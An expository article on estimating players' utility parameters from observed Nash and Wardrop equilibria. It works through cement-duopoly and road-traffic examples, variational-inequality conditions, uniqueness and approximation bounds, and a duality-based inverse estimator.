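# Recovering Utility Parameters from Observed Equilibria by Inverse Optimization and Inverse Variational Inequalities

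## Games, utilities and the inverse problem

Recovering utility parameters from observed equilibria is a problem in game theory, economics and operations research. An analyst observes several decision makers whose choices affect one another and tries to infer their objectives from what they do. The decision makers might be drivers on a road network or power companies bidding into an electricity market. Traffic counts and bids are often recorded, but the value a driver puts on ten minutes or the cost of running a power plant for another hour usually isn't. To estimate these, researchers make the strong assumption that the recorded actions are at least roughly an equilibrium, a state in which nobody could do better by changing only their own action.

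### Two firms choosing quantities

A game consists of players, each with a set of possible actions and a utility function. Suppose the players are two firms that sell cement in the same region. Every month firm 1 chooses a quantity x₁ to produce and firm 2 chooses x₂, each between zero and the capacity of its plant. The pair x = (x₁, x₂) is a profile of actions, and the feasible set X contains every pair the two plants can produce. Both firms sell at the same price, which falls as their total output grows.

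A utility function ranks outcomes for one player. For a firm, profit is the obvious candidate, and a simple version of it would be

U_i(x, s; θ) = x_i · [s − b(x₁ + x₂)] − c_i · x_i

The term in square brackets is the price per tonne. The context, s, stands for outside conditions that an observer can see and that change from month to month. Here it is the level of demand, which is high in the building season and low in winter. θ stands for the fixed numbers that the observer can't see: b, which sets how steeply the price drops as output rises, and the firms' costs per tonne, c₁ and c₂.

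Because firm 2's quantity affects the price, it enters firm 1's profit too, and firm 1 cannot sensibly settle on a quantity without some view of what firm 2 will do. If firm 1 did know x₂, it could search its feasible quantities for the most profitable one. That quantity is its best response to x₂. A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which every player's action is a best response to the actions of the others. In symbols, x* is a Nash equilibrium if, for each player i,

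U_i(x*, s; θ) ≥ U_i(x_i, x*₋ᵢ, s; θ) for every feasible x_i

where x*₋ᵢ means the equilibrium actions of everyone except i. Only one player moves at a time in this test. Two cement firms in equilibrium could usually both earn more by cutting output together, but neither gains by cutting alone.

In the forward problem, the analyst computes the equilibrium from the utility functions, which are specified here by the values of b, c₁, c₂ and s. In the inverse problem, the analyst has a record of s and the pair of quantities for each of several months, and looks for values of b, c₁ and c₂ that would make every recorded pair an equilibrium for that month's s.

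Firms make mistakes, records contain errors, and the profit formula may be wrong, so there may be no parameter values that make the observed behavior an equilibrium. There may also be far too many such values. A utility function that gives every outcome the same score makes any behavior an equilibrium, because no one can gain by deviating. The analyst therefore always has at least one useless answer to exclude.

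### Why anyone wants the utilities

Estimated utilities are useful for predicting the effect of a change that the past data do not cover. If next month will look like the last twelve, an analyst can forecast each firm's output from a line fitted to past output and demand, without knowing b or the costs. But suppose the government plans a tax of t on every tonne of cement. No past month had the tax, so the fitted line cannot predict its effect. An analyst who has estimates of b and the costs can replace c_i with c_i + t and solve the forward problem again. This works only if the tax does not change b or the underlying costs, which the old data cannot confirm.

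A model that forecasts the effect of a policy can also help choose the policy. *Imputing a Convex Objective Function* (Keshavarz, Wang and Boyd, 2011) lists both uses, predicting the decision that will follow from given conditions and choosing conditions that will produce a desired decision, such as prices that bring consumer demand to a target level. Road tolls and auction rules can be chosen in the same way. *Data-Driven Estimation in Equilibrium using Inverse Optimization* (Bertsimas, Gupta and Paschalidis, 2013) points out that small errors in the assumed utilities can greatly change the computed equilibrium, and with it the design that looks best. It mentions Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower once drivers have adjusted their routes.

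Competition authorities want to know whether a firm has market power, meaning that it can hold its price above its marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. Outsiders can see the price but usually not the cost. They can estimate the cost with an equilibrium model, but the estimate depends on how they assume the firms behave. In the cement market, an analyst who already knows b can infer costs from a single month's price and quantities. The implied costs are highest if the firms treat the price as beyond their control, lower if each firm allows for its own effect on the price, and lowest if the two run a cartel. Someone with even a rough outside figure for costs can then check which assumption fits best. The economist Aviv Nevo took a similar approach to breakfast cereal in 2001 and, as Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2018) report in *Computational Rationalization*, found evidence against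 price-fixing.

### From inverse optimization to inverse games

Geophysicists worked on inverse problems well before optimizers did. They cannot measure the radius of the Earth's core directly, for example, so they infer it from measurable quantities that depend on it. Ahuja and Orlin (2001), in *Inverse Optimization*, trace optimizers' interest to papers on earthquake waves that Burton and Toint published in 1992 and 1994. In this application, a geological zone is divided into square cells, and the time a wave takes to pass between neighboring cells is unknown. If waves take the quickest path, their arrival times at recording stations can be used to estimate these unknown times, which makes the task an inverse shortest-path problem.

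Ahuja and Orlin gave the general treatment for linear programs, which minimize a weighted sum of variables subject to linear constraints. Their analyst has a feasible decision x⁰ and a prior guess c at the cost vector, and wants the cost vector d closest to c for which x⁰ is optimal. Linear programming theory provides a certificate of optimality, so the analyst need not compare x⁰ with every feasible alternative. The certificate is a set of multipliers that combine the constraints' coefficients into exactly d, with a multiplier of zero for each constraint that x⁰ satisfies with room to spare. Once x⁰ is known, these conditions are linear in d and the multipliers together. The inverse of a linear program is therefore itself a linear program, provided the distance from c to d is measured by the sum of the absolute changes or by the largest of them. Much of the later work also replaces the statement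 "this decision is optimal" with a certificate that is easy to handle in the unknowns.

One of their applications is setting tolls. Drivers who each pick their own cheapest route do not generally produce the traffic pattern with the lowest total travel cost. A planner can treat that pattern as x⁰ and look for the smallest increases in road costs, imposed as tolls, that would lead drivers to choose it. Here x⁰ is a target rather than an observation. Chan, Mahmood and Zhu's (2021) review of the field, *Inverse Optimization*, separates such design problems from estimation problems, where the decisions are data. It also separates "classical" models, which require every decision to be exactly optimal, from "data-driven" models, which penalize departures from optimality. Estimation nearly always needs a data-driven model, because real decisions seldom fit any one objective perfectly.

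Keshavarz and colleagues took an early step in that direction. They assume that many decisions have been observed, each under different known conditions, and that the unknown convex objective is a weighted sum of functions chosen in advance. They measure how far each decision is from satisfying the optimality conditions, then choose the weights that make these violations small overall. This is a convex optimization problem, so standard software solves it reliably. In one experiment, they simulated a consumer buying five products at 200 different sets of prices. The consumer's true utility involved square roots, while the fitted utility was quadratic, yet the fitted model's relative error was only 5.4% on the data used for fitting and 6% on fresh data. This is encouraging, but the simulated consumer always chose optimally, so the experiment tested how well the method handles a wrong utility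 formula and did not test it on noisy behavior.

One could apply this approach to each cement firm separately, treating the rival's quantity as another outside condition, because in equilibrium each firm solves an ordinary optimization problem given that quantity. However, b appears in both firms' profits, so the two estimates of b must match. Forecasting is harder still, because the rival's quantity is no longer known and both firms' best responses must hold simultaneously.

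Economists had been estimating models of firms in this position for some time, using an approach called structural estimation. The best-known example is the 1995 study of car prices by Steven Berry, James Levinsohn and Ariel Pakes. As Waugh and colleagues describe the approach, the economist first assumes a family of utility functions for buyers and sellers. Factors the economist cannot observe, such as a carmaker's production costs or some part of buyers' tastes, enter the model as random "shocks". The market's participants know the values of the shocks, but the economist knows only their distribution. The economist then assumes that sellers' prices are in equilibrium and searches for parameter values consistent with the observed market. The economist can use these values to infer, for instance, how much buyers value fuel economy or air conditioning, and which cars they regard as substitutes.

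In *Estimating Dynamic Models of Imperfect Competition*, Bajari, Benkard and Levin (2007) study games that unfold over time, where an investment today changes the market tomorrow. They assume a Markov perfect equilibrium, in which each firm's strategy depends only on the current state of the market and is a best response from every state onward. They first estimate from the data how firms act in each state and how the state evolves. They then estimate the remaining parameters by requiring the estimated strategies to be optimal, so they don't have to compute a new equilibrium for every trial value of the parameters.

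All of the structural work assumes that a true model of known form, with its randomness spelled out, generated the data. If that assumption is correct, the parameters have a direct economic meaning. However, Bertsimas and colleagues note that the resulting optimization problems are often non-convex, with large flat regions and several local optima, so a solver may stop at the wrong answer.

Computer scientists came to the question through games in which each player has a finite list of actions. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell, who first published their method in 2011, work with correlated equilibrium, a relative of Nash equilibrium in which a signal, such as a traffic light, recommends an action to each player and nobody gains by disobeying. They assume that utility is a weighted sum of measurable features, such as travel time and distance, with unknown weights. A player's regret is what that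 player could have gained by deviating. Their method accepts a prediction of the players' behavior only if, for every possible set of weights, it involves no more regret than the observed behavior, so the true weights need not be known. Among the accepted predictions, they choose the most random. Their aim is to forecast behavior, and the utilities are a means to that.

Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2016), in *Inverse Game Theory*, ask which utilities could have motivated observed equilibrium behavior. They study games that a few parameters can describe, including congestion games, where a player's payoff from using a road or other resource depends on how many players use it. For such games, they show how to find utilities consistent with a given correlated equilibrium in polynomial time, so the computation stays manageable as the game grows. Finding the utilities together with the structure of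 the game, such as who affects whom, is intractable in general. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, ask how many observations of two players' actions one needs to estimate the whole set of payoffs that would explain them.

Quantities of cement, prices and traffic flows, however, can vary continuously. The key paper for continuous actions is by Bertsimas and colleagues, posted in 2013 and published in 2015. They combined inverse optimization with the theory of variational inequalities. A variational inequality is a single mathematical condition that, for suitable utilities, a profile satisfies exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium. The same kind of condition describes traffic equilibria, and ordinary convex optimization is a special case. Their inverse problem is to find a single function that makes every observation an approximate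 solution of the variational inequality. To their knowledge, nobody had posed this problem before.

Bertsimas and colleagues also broke with the structural economists over the purpose of estimating utilities. They treat the system as a black box and claim only that the fitted model predicts well, not that it describes how the players think. It remains open to dispute how much the estimated utilities mean if the assumed game is wrong. Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Game Theory: An Incenter-Based Approach*, start from the same inverse variational inequality and propose a rule for choosing among the many parameter values that fit.

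The term "inverse variational inequality" also refers to a different problem, in which the function F is given, possibly only through simulation or noisy measurement, and the task is to find a point x such that F(x) lies in X and (y − F(x))ᵀx ≥ 0 for every y in X. Smith, Alizadeh and Jalilzadeh (2026), in *Regularized Projection Algorithms for Monotone Inverse Variational Inequalities*, use this formulation to choose road tolls x that keep the resulting traffic F(x) within set limits. This problem does not involve estimating a utility function from data.

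## Writing an equilibrium as a variational inequality

To check directly whether a strategy profile is a Nash equilibrium, an analyst has to compute a best response for every player. A variational inequality (VI) replaces these computations with one condition on the players' marginal utilities at that profile. This suits the inverse problem, because the analyst already knows the profile and is missing only the utilities.

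### The condition and its proof

Hold the context s and the parameters θ fixed, and write U_i(x) for player i's utility. Player i picks an action x_i, which may be one number or several, from a set X_i. The feasible set X is the product of these sets, meaning that it contains every combination of actions the players can choose separately. The gradient ∇_iU_i(x) lists the rates at which player i's utility rises as player i increases each component of x_i while everyone else stays put. Stacking the negatives of these gradients for all p players gives the pseudo-gradient:

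F(x) = (−∇₁U₁(x), …, −∇_pU_p(x))

It is only a "pseudo" gradient because each block comes from a different player's utility, and there may be no single function whose gradient is F. The VI is the problem of finding a profile x* in X such that

F(x*)ᵀ(x − x*) ≥ 0 for every x in X

Here x − x* is a move from x* to another feasible profile. Each player's utility rises fastest along their own part of −F(x*), and the inequality means that no feasible move has a positive component along −F(x*). If x* lies in the interior of X, small moves in every direction are feasible, so the inequality can hold only if F(x*) = 0. On the boundary, F(x*) can be nonzero as long as the constraints block the moves the players would like to make.

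The equivalence with Nash equilibrium requires two assumptions. Each X_i must be convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Each U_i must be differentiable and, for any fixed actions of the others, concave in x_i, which means its graph never rises above a tangent line.

Suppose first that x* is a Nash equilibrium, and take any x in X. Because X_i is convex, player i can move any fraction t of the way from x*_i to x_i and remain in X_i. Since x*_i is a best response, this move cannot raise U_i. Dividing the change in utility by t and letting t shrink to zero gives ∇_iU_i(x*)ᵀ(x_i − x*_i) ≤ 0. In terms of player i's block of F, this is F_i(x*)ᵀ(x_i − x*_i) ≥ 0. Adding these inequalities over all players gives the VI.

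Now suppose that x* solves the VI and that player i considers switching to x_i. The profile in which i plays x_i and the others keep to x* belongs to X, so the VI applies to it. The other players have not moved, so their terms vanish and only F_i(x*)ᵀ(x_i − x*_i) ≥ 0 remains. By concavity,

U_i(x_i, x*₋ᵢ) ≤ U_i(x*) + ∇_iU_i(x*)ᵀ(x_i − x*_i)

and the last term is zero or negative. Player i gains nothing by switching, and the same goes for everyone else, so x* is a Nash equilibrium.

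Only the second half uses concavity. Without it, the VI would rule out small profitable deviations but not large ones. Both halves use the product form of X. In the first half, it ensures that each player could have switched alone to their component of an arbitrary x. In the second, it ensures that a deviation by one player stays inside X. Facchinei and Kanzow (2007), in *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems*, state the same equivalence for players who minimize costs, so F stacks the cost gradients without the minus signs.

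### The two cement firms

In the cement market, let demand be s = 10, let the price fall by one for each unit of output (b = 1), and let the firms' costs be c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 4. Each firm's profit is then

U_i = x_i(10 − x₁ − x₂) − c_i x_i

and differentiating it and changing the sign gives

F₁(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ − 9
F₂(x) = x₁ + 2x₂ − 6

If the plants have no capacity limits, the equilibrium is (4, 1), where both expressions are zero. The price is 5. Firm 1 earns 16, and firm 2, which has a higher cost, earns 1.

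Now suppose firm 1 can produce at most 3 units and firm 2 at most 5. The old equilibrium is out of reach. Firm 1 runs at full capacity, firm 2's best response to that is 1.5, and the equilibrium is (3, 1.5). At this point F = (−1.5, 0), and the VI reads

−1.5(x₁ − 3) + 0·(x₂ − 1.5) ≥ 0

This holds for every feasible profile because x₁ cannot exceed 3. Firm 1's marginal profit is 1.5, and it would produce 3.75 against firm 2's output of 1.5 if its plant were large enough. When an action has to lie in an interval, the VI requires F_i to be zero if the action is strictly inside the interval, zero or negative at the upper limit, and zero or positive at the lower limit.

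Many authors instead characterize equilibrium by setting every player's gradient to zero. Bertsimas and colleagues point out that this is valid only if each best response lies strictly inside the player's feasible set. That is often a fair assumption, but regulators cap prices in markets such as electricity, and firms may well charge the maximum. Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes use the zero-gradient condition in their study of car prices, so they have to assume that such cases do not arise. For the capped cement firms, the condition gives an estimate of 2.5 for firm 1's cost, when the true cost is 1.

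### Convex optimization and road traffic

If a single player minimizes a cost f over X, then F = ∇f and the VI is the first-order condition for an optimum. Paccagnan (2019), in *Distributed control and game design*, states that every local minimizer of f over a closed convex set solves the VI, and that if f is convex, every solution of the VI is a global minimizer.

Some games with several players are also optimization problems in disguise. The test is the Jacobian of F, the matrix of its partial derivatives. For the two cement firms it is

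[ 2  1 ]
[ 1  2 ]

This matrix is symmetric, because an extra unit from firm 2 lowers firm 1's marginal profit by as much as an extra unit from firm 1 lowers firm 2's. A symmetric Jacobian on a convex set means that F is the gradient of some function, in this case

Φ(x) = x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂² − 9x₁ − 6x₂

Minimizing Φ over the feasible set gives the equilibrium, with or without the caps, even though Φ is neither firm's own objective. Game theorists call a game with such a function a potential game. Φ also differs from the negative of the firms' total profit, which has 2x₁x₂ where Φ has x₁x₂. A cartel that maximized total profit would close firm 2's plant and produce 4.5 units at firm 1's, if capacity allowed.

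The symmetry fails if, for example, builders prefer firm 1's cement, so that each unit from firm 2 lowers firm 1's price by only 0.5, while each unit from firm 1 still lowers firm 2's price by 1. The off-diagonal entries are then 0.5 and 1, so no function has F as its gradient. Doubling firm 1's utility would restore the symmetry here, but with many players such a rescaling may not exist. The VI does not require symmetry. *A variational inequality framework for network games* (Parise and Ozdaglar, 2017) uses VIs to study games where each person's cost depends on a weighted sum of their neighbors' actions. Earlier work on such games often relied on a potential, which in the standard quadratic model requires that any two people affect each other's marginal costs equally. The VI approach also applies to networks in which influence runs mostly one way.

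Road traffic gives a different kind of equilibrium. Let x list the flow on each stretch of road, let X contain the flow patterns that get everyone from their origin to their destination, and let c(x) list the cost of travelling each stretch, such as the time it takes. A flow pattern is a Wardrop equilibrium if, between any origin and destination, every route in use costs no more than any other route. These patterns are the solutions of the VI with F = c:

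c(x*)ᵀ(x − x*) ≥ 0 for every x in X

To see why, we can hold all costs fixed at their current level c(x*). The inequality then means that no rearrangement of drivers can lower the total cost. This is true if every driver is already on a cheapest route. If some drivers are on a route that costs more than an alternative, moving a few of them to the alternative lowers the total, and the inequality fails.

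Suppose 10,000 cars choose between two roads. The first takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every thousand cars on it, and the second always takes 16 minutes. In equilibrium, 6,000 cars use the first road and 4,000 the second, and both take 16 minutes. If the second road took 25 minutes, all 10,000 cars would use the first and spend 20 minutes on it. The travel times would then be unequal, but the VI would still hold, since moving any cars to the slower road would add 5 minutes for each. Because the second road is empty, the equilibrium lies on the boundary of the feasible set, as it does with firm 1's capacity limit.

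If the travel time on each road depends only on the traffic on that road, the Jacobian of c is diagonal and therefore symmetric, so the equilibrium again solves an optimization problem. The Jacobian is no longer symmetric if the network has a junction where turning cars have to wait for oncoming ones but not the other way round.

A driver in a Wardrop equilibrium ignores their own contribution to congestion, whereas a player in a Nash equilibrium takes their own effect into account. Cement firms would behave like Wardrop drivers if they took the price as given. The difference between the two equilibria shrinks as the number of players grows. *Nash and Wardrop equilibria in aggregative games with coupling constraints* (2017) treats games in which each player responds to the average action, writes both kinds of equilibrium as VIs, and bounds the distance between them by a quantity that falls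 as the population grows. In the cement market, two firms that both had a cost of 1 would produce a total of 6 units in a Nash equilibrium and 9 if they took the price as given. With a hundred such firms, the Nash total would be about 8.9, while the price-taking total would still be 9.

### When an equilibrium exists and when it is the only one

A VI has at least one solution if F is continuous and X is nonempty, convex and compact (closed and bounded). The usual proof maps each profile x in X to the point of X nearest to x − F(x). This map is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some profile unchanged, and any such profile solves the VI.

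An equilibrium may not exist when the players' action sets are unbounded. Facchinei and Kanzow give an example in which two players can choose any real numbers x and y. The first player's best response is x = y, and the second player's is y = x + 1. No pair of numbers satisfies both conditions, even though each player's cost is strongly convex in their own action. If both players had to choose numbers between 0 and 10, the equilibrium would be (10, 10).

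A continuous F and a convex, compact X guarantee that an equilibrium exists but not that it is unique, although Bertsimas and colleagues give them as an example of assumptions that guarantee both. Suppose that each cement firm has a cost of 1 and a capacity of 5, and that a firm's price falls by 3 for each unit its rival sells but still by only 1 for each unit of its own. Then F_i = 2x_i + 3x_j − 9, where j is the rival. F is continuous, X is convex and compact, and each firm's profit is strictly concave in its own output, yet there are three equilibria. Both firms can produce 1.8, or either one can produce 4.5 while the other produces nothing.

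What ensures uniqueness is a condition on F as a whole. F is strictly monotone if

(F(x) − F(y))ᵀ(x − y) > 0 for all distinct x and y in X

If x and y both solve the VI, then F(x)ᵀ(y − x) ≥ 0 and F(y)ᵀ(x − y) ≥ 0. Adding the two inequalities gives (F(x) − F(y))ᵀ(x − y) ≤ 0, which contradicts strict monotonicity unless x = y. Strict monotonicity therefore guarantees at most one solution, but existence needs a separate argument. *Equilibrium and Pricing in Consumer Networks with Nonlinear Utilities* (2026) has separate theorems for existence and uniqueness. *Geometric Convergence of Gradient Play Algorithms for Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking* (2018) notes that without strong monotonicity, compact action sets guarantee only existence.

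Strong monotonicity asks for a little more, namely a number μ > 0 such that

(F(x) − F(y))ᵀ(x − y) ≥ μ‖x − y‖² for all x and y in X

With this condition, as Parise and Ozdaglar explain, a continuous F has exactly one solution on any nonempty closed convex set, even an unbounded one. If F is differentiable, one can check the condition by averaging the Jacobian with its transpose and finding the smallest eigenvalue of the result, which must be at least μ everywhere. For the original two firms, a direct calculation is just as easy. Writing d for x − y, the left-hand side is

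2d₁² + 2d₁d₂ + 2d₂² = d₁² + d₂² + (d₁ + d₂)² ≥ ‖d‖²

so μ = 1. The two sides are equal when one firm's output rises by exactly as much as the other's falls.

Concave payoffs do not guarantee that F is monotone. Tatarenko, Latafat and Bemporad (2026), in *A Hierarchical Variational Inequality Approach to Generalized Nash Equilibrium Seeking*, warn that F may not be strongly monotone even when each player's cost is strongly convex in that player's own action, because monotonicity also depends on how strongly the players affect one another. The firms with three equilibria are an example, since their cross effects have a coefficient of 3, larger than the coefficient of 2 on their own-output effects.

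Monotonicity is sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary. Suppose firm 2's profit did not depend on firm 1, while firm 1's depended heavily on firm 2. F could fail to be monotone, but firm 2 would still have one best output and firm 1 one best response to it. Parise and Ozdaglar use a weaker condition that covers such cases when X has the product form. It requires a fixed η > 0 such that, for any two profiles x and y, at least one player i satisfies (F_i(x) − F_i(y))ᵀ(x_i − y_i) ≥ η‖x − y‖².

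For the inverse problem, uniqueness matters mainly when an analyst uses a fitted model to predict which equilibrium will come next. The existence of other equilibria does not affect whether an observed profile satisfies the VI.

### Approximate equilibria

To allow for imperfect data, an analyst needs a measure of how badly a profile fails the VI. The VI residual of an observed profile x̂ in X is the largest value of F(x̂)ᵀ(x̂ − x) over all x in X. It is never negative, because x = x̂ gives zero, and it equals zero exactly when x̂ solves the VI. The profile x̂ is an ε-approximate equilibrium if its residual is at most ε, or in other words if

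F(x̂)ᵀ(x − x̂) ≥ −ε for every x in X

Since a concave utility function lies below its tangent, player i can gain at most the largest value of F_i(x̂)ᵀ(x̂_i − x_i) by deviating. The residual is the sum of these values over the players, so in an ε-approximate equilibrium the players' gains from each deviating alone add up to at most ε.

However, the residual can be much larger than the gains. In the capped market, suppose an analyst observes (3, 1), where firm 2 produces half a unit too little. Here F = (−2, −1). Firm 1 is at its limit and contributes nothing to the residual. Firm 2's marginal profit is 1 and it has room to expand by 4 units, so the residual is 4. But its marginal profit falls as its output rises and reaches zero at 1.5, so firm 2 could gain only 0.25. If its capacity were 2 instead of 5, the residual would be 1, although its output and forgone profit would be the same.

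Under strong monotonicity, a small residual also means that the observed profile is close to the equilibrium x*. The proof takes three steps:

1. Putting x = x* in the definition of an ε-approximate equilibrium gives F(x̂)ᵀ(x̂ − x*) ≤ ε.
2. Since x* solves the VI and x̂ is feasible, F(x*)ᵀ(x̂ − x*) ≥ 0.
3. Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives (F(x̂) − F(x*))ᵀ(x̂ − x*) ≤ ε, and by strong monotonicity the left-hand side is at least μ‖x̂ − x*‖².

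Therefore

‖x̂ − x*‖ ≤ √(ε/μ)

Jong-Shi Pang proved this kind of bound in 1987 as a way to decide when an algorithm should stop. Bertsimas and colleagues reinterpret it as a statement about imperfect equilibria and later need it to show that a fitted model predicts well. At (3, 1), with ε = 4 and μ = 1, the bound places the equilibrium within a distance of 2 of that point. The true distance is 0.5, so the bound is correct but loose.

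The bound gets looser as the utilities get flatter. For a general price slope b, the same calculation gives μ = b. If b were 0.01, a residual of 4 would place the equilibrium only within a distance of 20, because a firm that loses almost nothing by being far from its best output may well be far from it. The size of the residual also means little by itself, because multiplying every utility by ten multiplies both ε and μ by ten and leaves the bound unchanged.

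### Games that do not fit

Fixed costs are a common reason why Nash equilibria and solutions of the VI differ. Suppose that firm 2, in the market without caps, must pay 2 to fire its kiln in any month when it produces. Its marginal profit at (4, 1) is still zero, so this profile passes the test F = 0, but firm 2 now loses 1 there and would do better to produce nothing. The real equilibrium is (4.5, 0), which fails the test because the formula for firm 2's marginal profit gives a positive value there. The fixed cost has made firm 2's profit both non-concave and discontinuous at zero output. If a utility is differentiable but not concave, a Nash equilibrium still solves the VI, because the proof of that direction does not use concavity, but a solution of the VI may not be an equilibrium. The true utilities would then still pass the test, but so might utilities under which the observed actions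 are not best responses.

The other half of the proof fails for discrete actions because it requires a player to be able to move a small fraction of the way toward an alternative. Suppose a firm can buy either no ship or one ship, and its utility from x ships is −(x − 0.6)². Buying one ship is better because 1 is closer to 0.6 than 0 is. But F(1) = 0.8, and the move from one ship to none gives 0.8 × (0 − 1) = −0.8, so the best action violates the VI. If players randomize, an analyst can treat their probabilities as the actions. The equivalence then holds again, because the probabilities form a convex set and expected utility is linear in a player's own probabilities. However, the analyst observes only the actions and has to estimate the probabilities from repeated play. Bertsimas and colleagues restrict their method to continuous problems and acknowledge that some structural techniques can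 handle discrete features.

When players share a constraint, they play a generalized Nash game, in which the actions open to player i depend on what the others do. The fixed set X_i then becomes X_i(x₋ᵢ), and in a generalized Nash equilibrium no player can gain by switching to another action in that set. Facchinei and Kanzow trace the idea to Gerard Debreu, who introduced it in 1952 in preparation for his work with Kenneth Arrow on economic equilibrium. Some game theorists objected that this is not a game, since players who choose simultaneously cannot know which of their actions are feasible. Facchinei and Kanzow consider this view too narrow. Firms share power lines and pollution limits, and engineers sometimes compute such an equilibrium simply because they want to impose it.

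For convex problems of this kind, the corresponding condition is a quasi-variational inequality, in which the feasible set depends on the solution. A solution is a profile x* in X(x*) such that F(x*)ᵀ(x − x*) ≥ 0 for every x in X(x*), where X(x*) is the product of the sets X_i(x*₋ᵢ). Quasi-variational inequalities have a much less developed theory than ordinary VIs.

If the set of jointly feasible profiles is convex, any solution of the ordinary VI over that set is a generalized Nash equilibrium, because any deviation that a player could make alone leads to another profile in the set. But some generalized Nash equilibria do not solve the VI. Suppose the cement firms have no caps of their own but share a railway that can carry at most 4 units in total. Every split of the 4 units that gives firm 2 between 0 and 2 is a generalized Nash equilibrium. At (2, 2), for example, firm 1 would like to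 produce more but cannot ship it, and firm 2 does not want to change its output. The VI, however, must also hold for joint moves that neither firm could make alone. Since F = (−3, 0) at (2, 2), shifting one unit from firm 2 to firm 1 makes the VI's left-hand side −3, which violates the inequality.

In this range, the VI's only solution is (3.5, 0.5), where both firms have a marginal profit of 1.5. Such solutions are called variational equilibria, and Tatarenko and colleagues regard them as economically meaningful because all players face the same shadow price for the shared resource. The firms would reach (3.5, 0.5) if the railway charged each of them 1.5 per unit, but there is no reason to expect this outcome if the railway allots space by some other rule. The variational equilibrium also depends on the units of utility, as Facchinei and Kanzow show with a similar example. Doubling firm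 2's utility changes neither its decisions nor the generalized Nash equilibria, but it moves the variational equilibrium to (3, 1). An analyst who applies the VI to such data therefore assumes something about how the players' utilities compare, which an ordinary Nash equilibrium never requires. Allen, Dickerson and Gabriel (2021), in *Using Inverse Optimization to Learn Cost Functions in Generalized Nash Games*, make the common-price assumption when they estimate drivers' costs on roads with shared capacity.

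## Estimating utility parameters from observed equilibria

In the inverse problem, the VI constrains the unknown utilities. Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026), in *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, call this the most common approach to inverse game theory. Bertsimas and colleagues turned it into an optimization problem that standard software can often solve.

### One slack for each observation

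The data are N observations. Observation j consists of the profile x̂_j that the players chose, the context s_j, and the feasible set X_j, which can also vary between observations. For example, a cement plant has less capacity in a month when a kiln is under repair. The parameters θ are the same in every observation. With x̂_j and s_j fixed at their observed values, the pseudo-gradient depends only on θ, so we can write it as F(x̂_j; θ).

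Each observation gets a slack ε_j, and the estimator keeps the slacks as small as possible:

minimize ‖ε‖ over θ and ε = (ε₁, …, ε_N)
subject to F(x̂_j; θ)ᵀ(x − x̂_j) ≥ −ε_j for every x in X_j and every j

The smallest feasible slack for observation j is its VI residual, so the estimator picks the θ that makes the residuals small overall. The slacks can be as large as necessary, so an estimate exists even when no θ explains the data exactly. The analyst can restrict θ to a set Θ, for instance to rule out negative costs, and usually needs a normalization to exclude the trivial solution θ = 0.

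The condition is hard to check because "for every x in X_j" stands for infinitely many inequalities. If each action only has to lie between two limits, checking the corners of X_j is enough, because the left-hand side is linear in x. But 20 such actions give 1,048,576 corners for each observation. Cui and colleagues also face a number of constraints that grows with the number of players and the range of possible behavior.

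### Replacing the inequalities with a certificate

Take a single observation and drop the subscript j. Rearranging the constraint gives

F(x̂; θ)ᵀx̂ − ε ≤ F(x̂; θ)ᵀx for every x in X

This holds for every x if it holds for the x that minimizes the right-hand side. For any given θ, F(x̂; θ) is a fixed vector, so the analyst needs only a good lower bound on a linear function over X.

Suppose that X = {x : Ax = b, x ≥ 0}. Any set described by linear equations and inequalities fits this form after the addition of some extra variables. Now take any vector y with Aᵀy ≤ F(x̂; θ). Then every feasible x satisfies

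F(x̂; θ)ᵀx ≥ (Aᵀy)ᵀx = yᵀAx = bᵀy

The first step uses x ≥ 0 and the last uses Ax = b. Therefore bᵀy is a lower bound on F(x̂; θ)ᵀx over X, and we can compute it without searching over X. If y also satisfies F(x̂; θ)ᵀx̂ − bᵀy ≤ ε, then F(x̂; θ)ᵀ(x − x̂) ≥ −ε for every x in X, so x̂ is an ε-approximate equilibrium.

The estimator also needs the converse, that every good θ has a certificate, because otherwise it might reject a good θ. By strong duality, if the constraints are linear and F(x̂; θ)ᵀx has a minimum, some y gives a lower bound bᵀy equal to that minimum.

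Bertsimas and colleagues also allow curved feasible sets, such as ellipsoids, by replacing x ≥ 0 with the requirement that x lie in a convex cone C. The condition Aᵀy ≤ F(x̂; θ) then becomes the requirement that F(x̂; θ) − Aᵀy lie in the dual cone, which is C itself for the most commonly used cones. Strong duality then also requires the Slater condition, that some feasible point lies in the interior of C.

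Without this condition, an optimal point may have no certificate. Suppose someone records a plant's closure as x² ≤ 0, where x is output. Zero is the only feasible output, so it is optimal whatever the marginal profit. But a certificate would need a multiplier μ with F + 2μx = 0 at x = 0, and no such μ exists unless F is zero. Writing the constraint as x = 0 removes the problem. Bertsimas and colleagues consider the condition mild because an analyst can clean the data this way beforehand.

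The full estimator is now a problem with finitely many variables and constraints:

minimize ‖ε‖ over θ in Θ, y₁, …, y_N and ε
subject to A_jᵀy_j ≤ F(x̂_j; θ) and F(x̂_j; θ)ᵀx̂_j − b_jᵀy_j ≤ ε_j for every j

For the two cement firms, ten years of monthly data would add 240 dual variables and 120 slacks to the unknown parameters.

In the certificate for a road network, the vector y assigns a time to each junction, and the first constraint requires that the times at the two ends of a road differ by no more than the time it takes to drive along it. The optimal y gives the quickest journey time at current traffic levels. The slack is the total time that drivers spend minus the total they would spend if they could all take a quickest route without changing the travel times. Suppose that, in the earlier example of 10,000 cars and two roads, an analyst sees 7,000 cars on the first road and 3,000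 on the second. The roads take 17 and 16 minutes, so the drivers spend 167,000 minutes in total, compared with 160,000 if each took 16 minutes. The residual is 7,000 minutes, one minute for each driver on the slower road.

Since Ax̂ = b, the left-hand side of the second constraint equals the sum over k of x̂_k(F_k − (Aᵀy)_k). Every term is zero or positive when the constraints are linear, so zero slack means that, for each k, either x̂_k = 0 or F_k = (Aᵀy)_k, a condition called complementarity.

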